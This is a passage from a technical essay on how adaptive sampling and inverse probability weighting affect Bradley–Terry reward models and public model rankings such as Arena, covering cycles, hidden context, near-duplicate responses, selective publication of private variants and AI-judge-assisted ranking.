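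Ignorable selection can still bias an average. To work out how an estimate would vary over repeated studies, Rubin also requires the votes to be "observed at random", meaning that which votes are missing doesn't depend on the recorded votes either. Adaptive sampling breaks this condition by design, so the plain average in the earlier three-vote example came to 0.4375 instead of 0.5, even though the selection was ignorable. This bias shrinks as votes accumulate.

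Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, find that statisticians have used the term for two conditions, one concerning only the pattern of missing data that occurred and the other concerning every pattern that could have occurred. They worry that practitioners take ignorability as a general licence to forget about missing data. This can be dangerous with human comparisons, because the ignorability theorem only compares sets of scores within the assumed model. The selection probabilities disappear from the formula, but the number of votes on each pair remains. If no scores can fit every pair, these numbers determine which pairs the scores fit well.

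### Three responses and two rankings

Suppose people prefer response A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting scores solve one equation for each response i,

Σ_j n_ij [p_ij − σ(s_i − s_j)] = 0,

where n_ij is the number of votes on i against j and p_ij is the share that i won. Each response therefore wins as many comparisons under the fitted scores as it did in the data. Let the pair A–C have w votes for every vote on A–B and every vote on B–C. The equations for A and B are then

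[0.7 − σ(s_A − s_B)] + w[0.4 − σ(s_A − s_C)] = 0

[0.3 − σ(s_B − s_A)] + [0.7 − σ(s_B − s_C)] = 0,

and the equation for C follows from them. The equation for B forces A's lead over B to equal B's lead over C. Calling this lead d turns the equation for A into σ(d) + wσ(2d) = 0.7 + 0.4w.

| Votes on A–C per vote on each other pair | A's lead over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0 | Three-way tie |
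| 8 | −0.28 | C, B, A |

Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the solution depends only on the proportions. In the last row, the fitted scores imply that B beats A 54% of the time, but people actually prefer A 70% of the time. Such lopsided exposure could easily arise if a platform sends extra votes to the closest contest, which here is A against C, since 60–40 is closer than 70–30.

Inverse probability weighting restores the first ranking. The selection probabilities in the last row are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the weights are 10, 10 and 1.25. Each pair then has the same total weight, and A again leads C by about 0.27. With 10,000 votes, the standard error of this lead is about 0.03, close to its value under even sampling. The unweighted fit has a standard error of about 0.02, so an analyst who skipped the weights would report the reversed ranking with high confidence.

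The square-root weights that improve confidence intervals are not enough here. They reduce the effective ratio from 8 to √8, or about 2.8. That is still above 2, so C stays ahead of A by about 0.10. This is why Bibaut and Kallus advise using full weights when the model may be wrong.

### Equal weighting as a choice of target

The votes don't determine whether pairs should be weighted equally. Sargent and colleagues weight every pair equally so that the target stays fixed when the sampling policy changes. But if users nearly always have to choose between A and C, a developer might reasonably want a ranking that reflects this. With eight votes on A–C for each vote on the other pairs, C wins 57% of its comparisons and A wins 43%, and these win rates are correct for that mix of comparisons. The problem arises when an algorithm sets the weights as a by-product of looking for informative pairs,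 because the developer then gets a ranking based on weights that nobody chose.

Even with equal exposure, the ranking depends on how the analyst defines a good model or response. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines several targets from the choice probabilities, without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds. One is the average win rate, which in the example is 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C. Another is Rank Centrality, which is based on a hypothetical user who keeps switching between options, with probabilities in proportion to how often each alternative beats the current one. An option's score is the share of time the user spends with it in the long run. The scores are 34.7% for A, 32.9% for C and 32.5% for B, so B and C change places. As Frauen and colleagues point out, social choice theorists have found no ranking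 method that is best by every standard.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general result behind the example. If p is the true probability that people prefer one response to another and q is the probability implied by the scores, the mismatch between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

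D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

D is zero when p and q are equal. Apart from constants, the usual training loss is the average of D over the pairs that people compared, weighted by how often each pair appeared. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's choices on those pairs. The table shows this for the three responses.

| Scores fitted with | Mismatch on A–B and on B–C | Mismatch on A–C | Average, equal exposure | Average, A–C eight times as often |
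|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| A–C eight times as often | 0.113 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.024 |

Each set of scores is the best available for its own mix of pairs. The scores in the second row fit A–C almost perfectly, but this makes them less accurate on the other two pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues show that if people choose according to a Bradley–Terry model, training recovers the true choice probabilities for every pair that had some chance of appearing. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent those probabilities.

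They also trained small neural networks on two artificial datasets, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that didn't. Both datasets had the same closest-fitting scores, and the networks approached those scores as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the dataset that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the other. Most of the remaining 6.6-point error came from the Bradley–Terry model itself.

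How the data were produced can suggest whether the model is right. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other. Strong dependence between them is therefore a reason to doubt the model, for instance when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one. Meta did something similar for Llama 3 when it ranked annotators' edited responses above the originals, as do some methods that correct length bias by rewriting.

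### Margin and connectivity

Two further properties of the data affect how many comparisons a developer needs. One is the margin, the gap between two responses' true scores. The other is connectivity, the version of overlap that Pukdee and colleagues also used in their study of best-of-N sampling. They combine the two in a bound that holds for every positive k:

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a margin of at least k − constant × C/(k² × connectivity).

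C grows with the complexity of the reward model and shrinks with more data. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

Pukdee and colleagues then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested every model on UltraFeedback comparisons, using labels from another reward model as the correct answers.

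| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The datasets also differ in their topics and judges, so four of them aren't enough to tell how much of the difference is due to connectivity. The version of the bound above also assumes that the reward model can represent the true scores. It describes how quickly a developer can learn those scores and doesn't cover the case where no such scores exist.

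### Raters who disagree

A cycle like the one in the example can arise even when every rater is consistent. It arises if 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 30% rank them C, A, B. The reward model's input doesn't identify which rater made each comparison.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received. The paper proves that a reward model trained on uniformly random pairs ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. In the example with equal exposure, this gives the ranking A, B, C.

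On-policy response pairs are rarely sampled uniformly. If a language model writes both responses independently, the score equations imply that the reward ranks each response by how often it beats that model's output. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best reward model can depend on the source of the responses, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward function.

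This could make repeated rounds of training cycle through the same answers. Suppose the language model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C then has the highest win rate against the model's output, at 56%. If training moves the model to writing C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, B has the highest win rate in the next round. If training then makes B the usual answer in the same way, A has the highest win rate. The developer would be back at the original model after three rounds, even with fresh, accurate judgments in each one.

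Even without a cycle, a reward model can rank responses differently from their average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most users say no when asked whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain 10, the average benefit is 1.2, but showing the information loses 80% of comparisons with leaving it out. Reweighting pairs can't change this, because there is only one pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method based on comparisons alone can always recover the order of average benefits. The orders do agree in some cases, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of ordinary random noise to every response.

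They found hidden context in HH-RLHF, which mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness in 4%, and one trained on both in 25%. The last figure presumably depends on the mix of the two kinds of judgment, so when developers choose how many of each to collect, they are partly making a decision about values.

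Their alternative is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. Scores from the mixed data had much more variation that the responses didn't explain, a sign of hidden context. When they gave each response a score near the bottom of its range, one version of the model preferred the harmful response in 13% of pairs instead of 32%, and was just as accurate about helpfulness. The range helps a developer notice disagreement, but giving disputed answers low scores would also penalize the Pell Grant answer.

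### Near-duplicate responses

Even when every pair gets the same number of votes, the ranking can depend on which responses are in the pool. Suppose the example also includes a response C′ that is almost identical to C. A then faces its strongest opponent twice, and B faces its weakest opponent twice. With equal exposure, A's average win rate over the other responses falls from 55% to 50%, while B's rises from 50% to 57%. B takes first place, although no one's preferences have changed. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, adding the copy would not change the scores in a large sample.

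*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model is sensitive to copies of a response. The fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate, apart from a small adjustment for the penalty that keeps scores from growing too large, and adding a copy changes these averages. Inverse probability weighting by pair doesn't help, because every pair is already equally likely to be selected.

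They propose weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. A response and its near-duplicate split roughly the weight that either would have had alone. In the example, counting C and C′ as half a response each restores the ranking A, B, C.

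Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris written by a language model. The same model simulated three kinds of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the original data, a standard reward model gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions of art scored highest. The scores from their weighted version changed very little.

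They acknowledge that this single case, with artificial raters and descriptions that fall neatly into topics, doesn't show how common the problem is. Their theory also requires many votes on every pair, whereas most pairs of texts get only one. The method depends on a good measure of similarity, too. Software could classify two medical answers that differ only in the dose as duplicates, though people would value them very differently.

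How to count duplicate answers depends on what a developer wants to know. If a chatbot gives nearly the same answer 30 times in 100, the developer should count it 30 times to measure how well the chatbot does in use, but probably only once to learn which kinds of answer people value.

### Designs that protect against a wrong model

Statisticians who design industrial experiments have faced a similar problem. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, distinguish variance error, which comes from noise in the measurements, from bias error, which comes from fitting a formula that is too simple. Optimal designs, such as D-optimal designs, reduce only variance error.

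Their simplest case is an experimenter who fits a straight line between −1 and 1 when the truth is a curve. Let c be the average squared distance of the measurement points from the centre, and let α be the curvature relative to the noise. With symmetrically placed points, the average squared error is proportional to

1 + 1/(3c) + α²[(c − 1/3)² + 4/45].

The terms before α² are variance error, and the rest is bias error. Spreading the points out always reduces the variance error, but beyond a certain distance it increases the bias error.

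| Where the error comes from | Best spread of the points, √c |
|---|---|
| Variance only | As wide as possible |
| Variance four times as large as bias | 0.72 |
| Equal parts | 0.62 |
| Bias only | 0.58 |

Even when variance error is four times as large as bias error, the best design is close to the one that ignores variance. In the case where the two errors are equal, putting every point at −1 or 1 would make the total error more than three times its minimum. Box and Draper conclude that an experimenter who must ignore one kind of error might do better to ignore variance.

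The same thing could happen with answer length. If people like longer answers only up to a point, a design for a reward that is linear in length would favour comparing very short answers with very long ones. The developer would learn the slope precisely but miss that medium-length answers are the most popular. With data only at the two ends, the developer couldn't even tell from the votes that the line was wrong. Box and Draper also want a design to expose a poor fit, which requires some measurements that would be unnecessary if the simple model were correct.

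For polynomials, they prove that bias is smallest when certain averages of the points, such as the mean and the average square, match those of a uniform distribution over the region of interest. The closest equivalent for human feedback would be to choose comparisons that resemble those the reward model will judge. This favours random draws from the target population of prompts and responses over a design that seeks out extremes. The analogy is loose, since their results concern least-squares fits of polynomials and a modern reward model is far more flexible.

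### How far a neural reward model escapes

A neural network can learn that people prefer medium-length answers, so with enough varied data it largely avoids the problem of fitting a line to a curve. With limited data, it still can't fit every comparison well, and it tends to fit the most frequent ones best. But even a very flexible reward model can't represent the cycle among A, B and C, because it gives each response a single score, so a larger network would produce the same two contradictory rankings.

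Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as inputs and predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other. In the example, this model would learn the true figures of 70%, 70% and 60% however often each pair was shown, provided all three appeared. Selection would then affect only the precision of each figure. For pairs that never appeared, the predictions would still depend on how well the network generalises.

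A preference model doesn't identify the best response, so the developer needs another way to choose. Munos and colleagues train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half of the time. In the example, the language model would write A and C 40% of the time each and B 20% of the time. Adding a copy of C would only divide C's 40% between the two versions. The Pell Grant information would still lose, because a preference model without access to a user's income predicts the majority's choice. Recording income and giving it to the preference model would address that problem.

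A developer who has recorded the selection probabilities can check whether selection matters by fitting the same votes with and without weights. If the Bradley–Terry model is right and every pair had some chance of appearing, the two fits estimate the same scores and should differ only by chance. With 10,000 votes in the three-response example, A would lead C by about 0.27 in one fit and trail by 0.28 in the other, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance. Agreement between the fits is weaker evidence that the model is right, because they will also agree when the model is wrong but exposure was nearly even.

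## What public model rankings show about adaptive sampling

Public rankings are the largest real-world test of adaptive sampling. A ranking site decides which models its visitors compare, collects votes for years and publishes scores that developers cite. Arena is the best documented of these sites. Its founders published a sampling rule and a weighting scheme in 2024. Outside researchers have since audited which models it shows and how often, and statisticians have simulated similar rules to check whether the resulting confidence intervals are valid.

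### The 2024 sampling rule

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, propose choosing each pair of models in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate. If a pair has n votes so far and S is the estimated variance of its result, its selection probability is proportional to

√(S/n) − √(S/(n + 1)).

An evenly matched pair with 100 votes is eight times as likely to be sampled next as an evenly matched pair with 400, but only 1.7 times as likely as a pair with 100 votes in which one model wins 90% of the time. The rule therefore favours close contests, but it favours pairs with few votes much more. In the long run, the number of votes on each pair is roughly proportional to S^(1/5), where S is the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p). The lopsided pair eventually collects about 82% as many votes as the even one, which is close to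 uniform sampling.

Chiang and colleagues estimate each pair's win rate by inverse probability weighting, using the probability of selecting that pair at the time of each vote. They then fit Bradley–Terry scores by minimising the usual loss with each vote divided by its pair's selection probability, so that every pair of models counts equally. Their standard errors remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

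They state two conditions for the confidence intervals around the win rates: every pair's probability of being sampled must stay above some fixed positive number, and these probabilities must approach fixed limits. The rule as written doesn't guarantee the first condition. If one model has lost every vote in a pair, the estimated variance can be zero, and the pair will never be sampled again. An exploration floor would prevent this.

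Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and simulated new votes from those scores. Estimating win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes under the adaptive rule and 6,800 under random sampling, a saving of 35%. Estimating scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes under the rule and 17,200 under random sampling, a saving of 5%. The saving is probably smaller for scores because each score pools votes against many opponents, so the choice of opponents matters less. The 5% figure is more relevant because the leaderboard ranks models by score, though it comes from simulated votes that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

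### When the scores are unbiased

Arena's current policy, dated April 2026, is simpler than the 2024 rule. Public models typically have an equal chance of being selected, except that new and leading models get extra exposure. Every comparison includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of comparisons involve only public models.

Arena claims that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever probabilities are used to sample pairs of models. This is correct, at least in large samples, if the set of models is fixed, the population of prompts and voters is stable, and every pair has a known, positive probability of being sampled. In practice, several of these conditions are doubtful.

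Arena's weights may not be the ones the theory requires, which are the inverse of the probability that a pair of models was chosen at the time of the vote. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 the site has weighted comparisons in inverse proportion to how often each pair appears. The two methods give similar results while prompts and voters stay the same, but they can differ when the prompts change. Suppose model A is compared with B mostly in a year when visitors ask about travel, and with C mostly in the next year, when they ask about code. Weighting by overall frequency makes the two pairs count equally, but the results for A against B still come mostly from travel prompts. Weighting by the probability at the time of each vote would give both years their proper share in both pairs.

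The population of prompts also changes when the platform finds new sources of votes. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. These conversations contain longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena found that voters in these sessions favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. It corrected for both biases after collection by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry fit, so the correction depends on those terms describing the biases accurately.

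Arena acknowledges that reweighting also widened the confidence intervals and left more models tied. The leaderboard now shows this uncertainty as a rank spread, which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above the model's own, and the worst comes from the same comparison in reverse. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In an October 2026 snapshot of the mathematics leaderboard that Sargent and colleagues cite, the top model's rank spread was 1 to 29.

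### Publishing the best of several variants

Reweighting votes cannot correct for a company choosing which model to publish after it has seen the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested many private variants of a model under code names and could publish only the best. Meta had 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers identified the variants' owners mainly by asking the models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

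When a company picks the variant with the highest score, that score will be too high on average, even if each variant's score is unbiased, because the choice favors variants that got lucky. Arena's scores are on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a model wins about half of its comparisons against opponents of known strength, its score has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. The table shows how far the best score would exceed the true one, on average, if the variants were equally good.

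| Equally good variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of comparisons, and many models' scores are that close. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling Arena, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, since two copies with intervals this wide would differ by about 12 points on average. But it doesn't answer the objection, because selecting the best score exploits this noise.

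Arena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena is also right that the effect fades as new votes arrive. If a company chose the best of 27 equally good variants after 1,000 votes each, and the published model then collected 3,000 new votes, pooling all 4,000 would reduce the average error from 22 points to about 5. Using only the new votes would remove it.

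When the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one also selects a better model. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Arena considers helping companies find their best model a benefit of the site. The improvement is real for Arena's voters, but a company that tests 27 variants has a better chance of finding it than one that tests a single model. The total gain is hard to estimate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objects that any estimate depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ.

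The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew they could test several private models at once. Arena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

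Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began labeling the scores of models that had previously appeared anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. This protects the consistency condition, because otherwise the votes would be for a different model. Testing of a public model can't be stopped once it has begun. But companies may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, but the April 2026 policy does neither.

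### Exposure and retirement

The audit also found large differences in how often models appeared. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google each took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons. The daily maximum was 22.0% for a model from xAI, 17.9% for one from Meta and 3.3% for one from Reka, a small company. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena was using the 2024 rule and recommended that it do so.

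Showing some models more often than others doesn't by itself bias a properly weighted ranking, but it makes the scores of rarely shown models less precise and gives more data to companies whose models are shown often. A company that serves its model through its own interface receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. These prompts are useful because many recur. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

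To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of examples, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70%. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the model won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a small Llama model, respectively. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena objects that an AI judge decided the ArenaHard results and that they don't represent its human votes. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how many places a company would gain. But if exposure produces training data that raises a model's score, reweighting won't remove the increase, because the model really has become better at what Arena measures.

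Retirement is harder to correct with weights, because a retired model's selection probability is zero. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as retired in practice because the site hardly ever showed them, while Arena's public code listed 47 as retired. By their count, Arena had retired about 80% of proprietary models, compared with 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source ones. In its 2026 policy, Arena promises to publish a list of all retired models.

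Singh and colleagues used four models and two kinds of task to simulate what happens when a model is retired while the mix of tasks is changing. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second, so B should win 55% of the time on an even mix. If D retires while every prompt is still of the first kind, B's recorded win rate against D will stay at 90%. Reweighting can't correct this, because the two models never met on the second kind of task. In the simulation, visitors moved from mostly the first kind of task to mostly the second, and retiring D halfway through changed the order of the whole ranking. The win rates were invented and the reversal was extreme, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena. Arena's prompts have certainly changed, with the share in languages other than English growing from 23.9%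 in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

Retiring models can also leave two groups of models with no comparisons between them, so the Bradley–Terry model can't place one group relative to the other. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 votes, Singh and colleagues restricted which models could be compared, and the resulting ranking put the bottom four in the wrong order. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model, so more votes would correct such errors as long as some chain of comparisons links all the models. Arena keeps old comparisons with retired models in its calculation, which helps to preserve these links.

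### Simulated rankings with and without weights

Nobody knows the true ranking of the models on Arena, so we can't directly check whether Arena's confidence intervals contain it. Sargent and colleagues built a simulated site where the true ranking is known. They used about 64,000 prompts with responses from 10 language models, and a reward model scored the responses in place of visitors. Each vote went to the response with the higher score, or counted as a tie if the scores were close. The target was again the Bradley–Terry scores that fit best when every pair of models counts equally. In each of 1,000 runs, a sampling rule chose the pairs for 10,000 votes.

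Sargent and colleagues tried four rules, each of which chose a pair at random 10% of the time.

- Greedy sampling picked pairs from the five models with the highest current scores. A pair of leading models was then about 40 times as likely to appear as any other pair.
- Uncertainty sampling favoured pairs with similar scores.
- The Arena 2024 rule was the one from Chiang and colleagues.
- The Arena 2025 rule, modelled on Arena's later description of its practice, gave each of the top 30% of models three times the usual weight. With the random choices included, a pair of leading models was about seven times as likely to appear as a pair of ordinary ones.

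The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals for the difference between two models' scores contained the true value. Each figure is the lowest among the 45 pairs of models.

| Sampling rule | Votes without weights | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40% | 88% |
| Uncertainty | 50% | 87% |
| Arena 2024 | 88% | 88% |
| Arena 2025 | 72% | 88% |

The weighted results are about as good as one could expect. With 1,000 runs, each coverage estimate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the lowest of the 45 estimates would fall near 88% even if every interval were exact. The unweighted intervals fail because the simulated votes do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs appear most often. The Arena 2024 rule needs no correction in this test because it spreads votes almost evenly.

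The simulation is good evidence that the weights matter, and that a rule as mild as extra exposure for leading models can distort an unweighted ranking. It is weaker evidence about Arena itself, which does use weights. Unlike a real site, the simulation also had a fixed population of prompts and ten models that never changed, and the analysts knew every selection probability. Sargent and colleagues leave rankings with preferences that shift over time to future work.

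Adaptive sampling appeared to help when the researchers used it to identify the best of ten models. They measured how often 10,000 votes were enough to certify the best model, meaning that the confidence intervals correctly placed it first and ruled out the other nine. A targeted rule made 90% of its choices from pairs that included a model not yet confirmed as first or ruled out. With weights in both cases, uniform sampling certified the best model in 38% of 200 runs and targeted sampling in 52%. The margin of error for the difference is roughly 10 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Chiang and colleagues had found a saving of only 5% when the aim was to estimate every score. Concentrating votes therefore seems to help more when an evaluator mainly cares about which model is best.

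### Adding an AI judge

With the same targeted sampling, an AI judge raised the certification rate from 52% to 74%. Sargent and colleagues call their method PP-Rank, short for Prediction-Powered Ranking. It uses the same idea as the method of Zrnic and Candès, in which predictions supply most of the information and human labels correct their errors. For the win rate of one pair of models, the estimate is

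λ × (1/N) Σ f(x_i) + (1/T) Σ (ξ_t/π_t)[Y_t − λf(x_t)].

The first sum runs over N extra prompts on which nobody voted, and f is the judge's predicted probability that the first model wins. The second sum runs over the T prompts on which people voted. ξ_t is 1 if the site showed this pair and 0 if it showed another, π_t is the probability of showing this pair, and Y_t is the vote. λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge.

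Suppose λ is 1 and the judge gives model A an average win probability of 70% on the extra prompts. Where people voted on this pair, the judge's predictions were 10 points too favourable to A on average, after weighting, so the estimate is 60%. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the weighted votes.

For a full ranking, PP-Rank subtracts the win probability that the scores imply from each vote and each prediction, as in the Bradley–Terry equations. It then looks for the scores that make the total zero. The software uses the data to estimate the λ that minimizes the total variance of the scores. A poor judge gets a λ near zero, so in large samples adding the judge can't increase that variance.

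When the judge replaced people entirely, the intervals almost never contained the true difference for at least one pair of models under each of the four sampling rules. An earlier method that combines votes and predictions without selection weights had a minimum coverage of 86% under the Arena 2024 rule, 17% under the Arena 2025 rule and 0% under the other two. PP-Rank's minimum coverage was 87% or 88% under all four rules, and its mean squared error was 30% to 36% lower than that of the weighted votes alone.

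The benefit would probably be smaller with real voters. The simulated voter is a reward model that always prefers the same response to a given prompt, while people disagree with one another and are sometimes inconsistent. A reward model's preferences are also more likely than a person's to match those of AI judges. Both differences make the judge's predictions more accurate in the simulation than they would be on a public site.

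### Why human votes cannot fade away

The operators of a site with a good AI judge might want to stop asking people about some pairs, but Sargent and colleagues prove a limit on doing so. If a pair's selection probability falls to zero over time, and people's votes on the pair are not fully predictable from the prompt, no estimator of its win rate can be regular at the √T rate. A regular estimator behaves stably when the true preferences change slightly, and the √T rate means that quadrupling the total number of votes halves the error.

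The judge can't remove this limit because its error on the pair is unknown, and only human votes on that pair can reveal it. Estimates may still improve, but more slowly. If the selection probability after t votes is 1/√t, the first million votes on the site will include about 2,000 on this pair, enough for a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Halving that standard error would take a total of 16 million votes on the site. With a constant probability of 1%, the first million votes would include 10,000 on this pair, and a total of four million would halve the standard error.

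A good judge allows a lower exploration floor. Sargent and colleagues calculated how far the floor could fall before PP-Rank's worst-case variance exceeded that of weighted votes at the original floor. They tested this on four simulated models with real models' prices, which ranged from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, and a sampling rule that favored the two cheapest. With a perfect judge, the evaluation cost 53% less at about the same precision. The saving was 14% with a judge whose predictions mixed correct and misleading probabilities equally, and 0.2% with an uninformative judge.

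### Deciding which labels to buy

The Arena 2024 rule ignores the price of a vote and how much a pair affects the ranking. DMLRank, a method from Frauen and colleagues, takes both into account. It starts from the ranking the evaluator wants, such as average win rates or Rank Centrality, and gives a pair of models on a given prompt a labelling probability proportional to

√(J²V/c).

V is the variance of the vote, J is how strongly the pair's win probability affects the ranking scores, and c is the cost of the label. The evaluator scales the probabilities to fit the budget, keeping each between a chosen floor and 1. If two pairs differ only in that a label for one costs four times as much, the evaluator should buy the more expensive label half as often. An evenly matched pair gets 1.7 times the probability of a pair with a 90–10 split, so in the long run this rule favours close contests more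 than the Arena 2024 rule does.

The rule minimises the total variance of the scores, but it requires the win probabilities that the evaluator wants to learn. Frauen and colleagues suggest estimating them from earlier votes or an AI judge, and making some choices at random in case the estimates are wrong. In a simulation with 1,500 prompts and a budget of 2,000, the average squared error was 8% lower than with random collection for average win rates, 4% lower for Bradley–Terry scores and 15% lower for Rank Centrality. The margins of error over 50 runs were larger than any of these differences, so the test doesn't establish that the rule helps. Frauen and colleagues also warn that rarely selected pairs can make the estimates unstable, and that no later adjustment of this kind can remove the bias if votes are missing for unrecorded reasons.

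### Rankings under constant observation

These intervals also assume a single analysis after a fixed number of votes. Arena instead lists a new model only once it has at least 1,000 votes and its rating "stabilizes", so the votes partly determine when the score appears. This probably has little effect on the score of a model that keeps receiving votes. It could matter more to a developer who monitors votes on two models and stops paying for them as soon as one model seems better.

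*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* offers a remedy called SERPANT. It tests every pair of models with a running measure of evidence, like the gambler's wealth in Khosravi and Huo's method, so the evaluator can stop early. It uses past results to choose which models to compare next, as in a tournament. An extension identifies the top few models without ranking the rest.

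Choosing questions adaptively doesn't always speed up such methods. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) compares several ways of choosing test questions while keeping confidence intervals valid at every moment. On synthetic data, choosing uniformly sometimes did better than the adaptive rules with both kinds of interval tested.

The guarantees also depend on how the questions arrive. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed sets of test questions scored objectively rather than by human votes. It shows that methods designed for a stream of independent, similar items can declare a winner between two models that are equally good on average, if each is better on different questions. The paper's method adds up the evidence only after each complete pass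 through the questions, and weights each block of related questions by its size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it settled 41 of the 45 comparisons among ten models after two passes.

The same danger exists with votes if similar prompts arrive together. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes on coding prompts and 40% on everything else, and half of all prompts are about code. The two models are then equally popular overall. But if the coding prompts arrive first, a gambler who stakes a fifth of their money on A at each vote will typically have 20 times their starting money after about 150 votes, and the test result will be that A is better.

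## Whether prompts, raters and missing votes matter more

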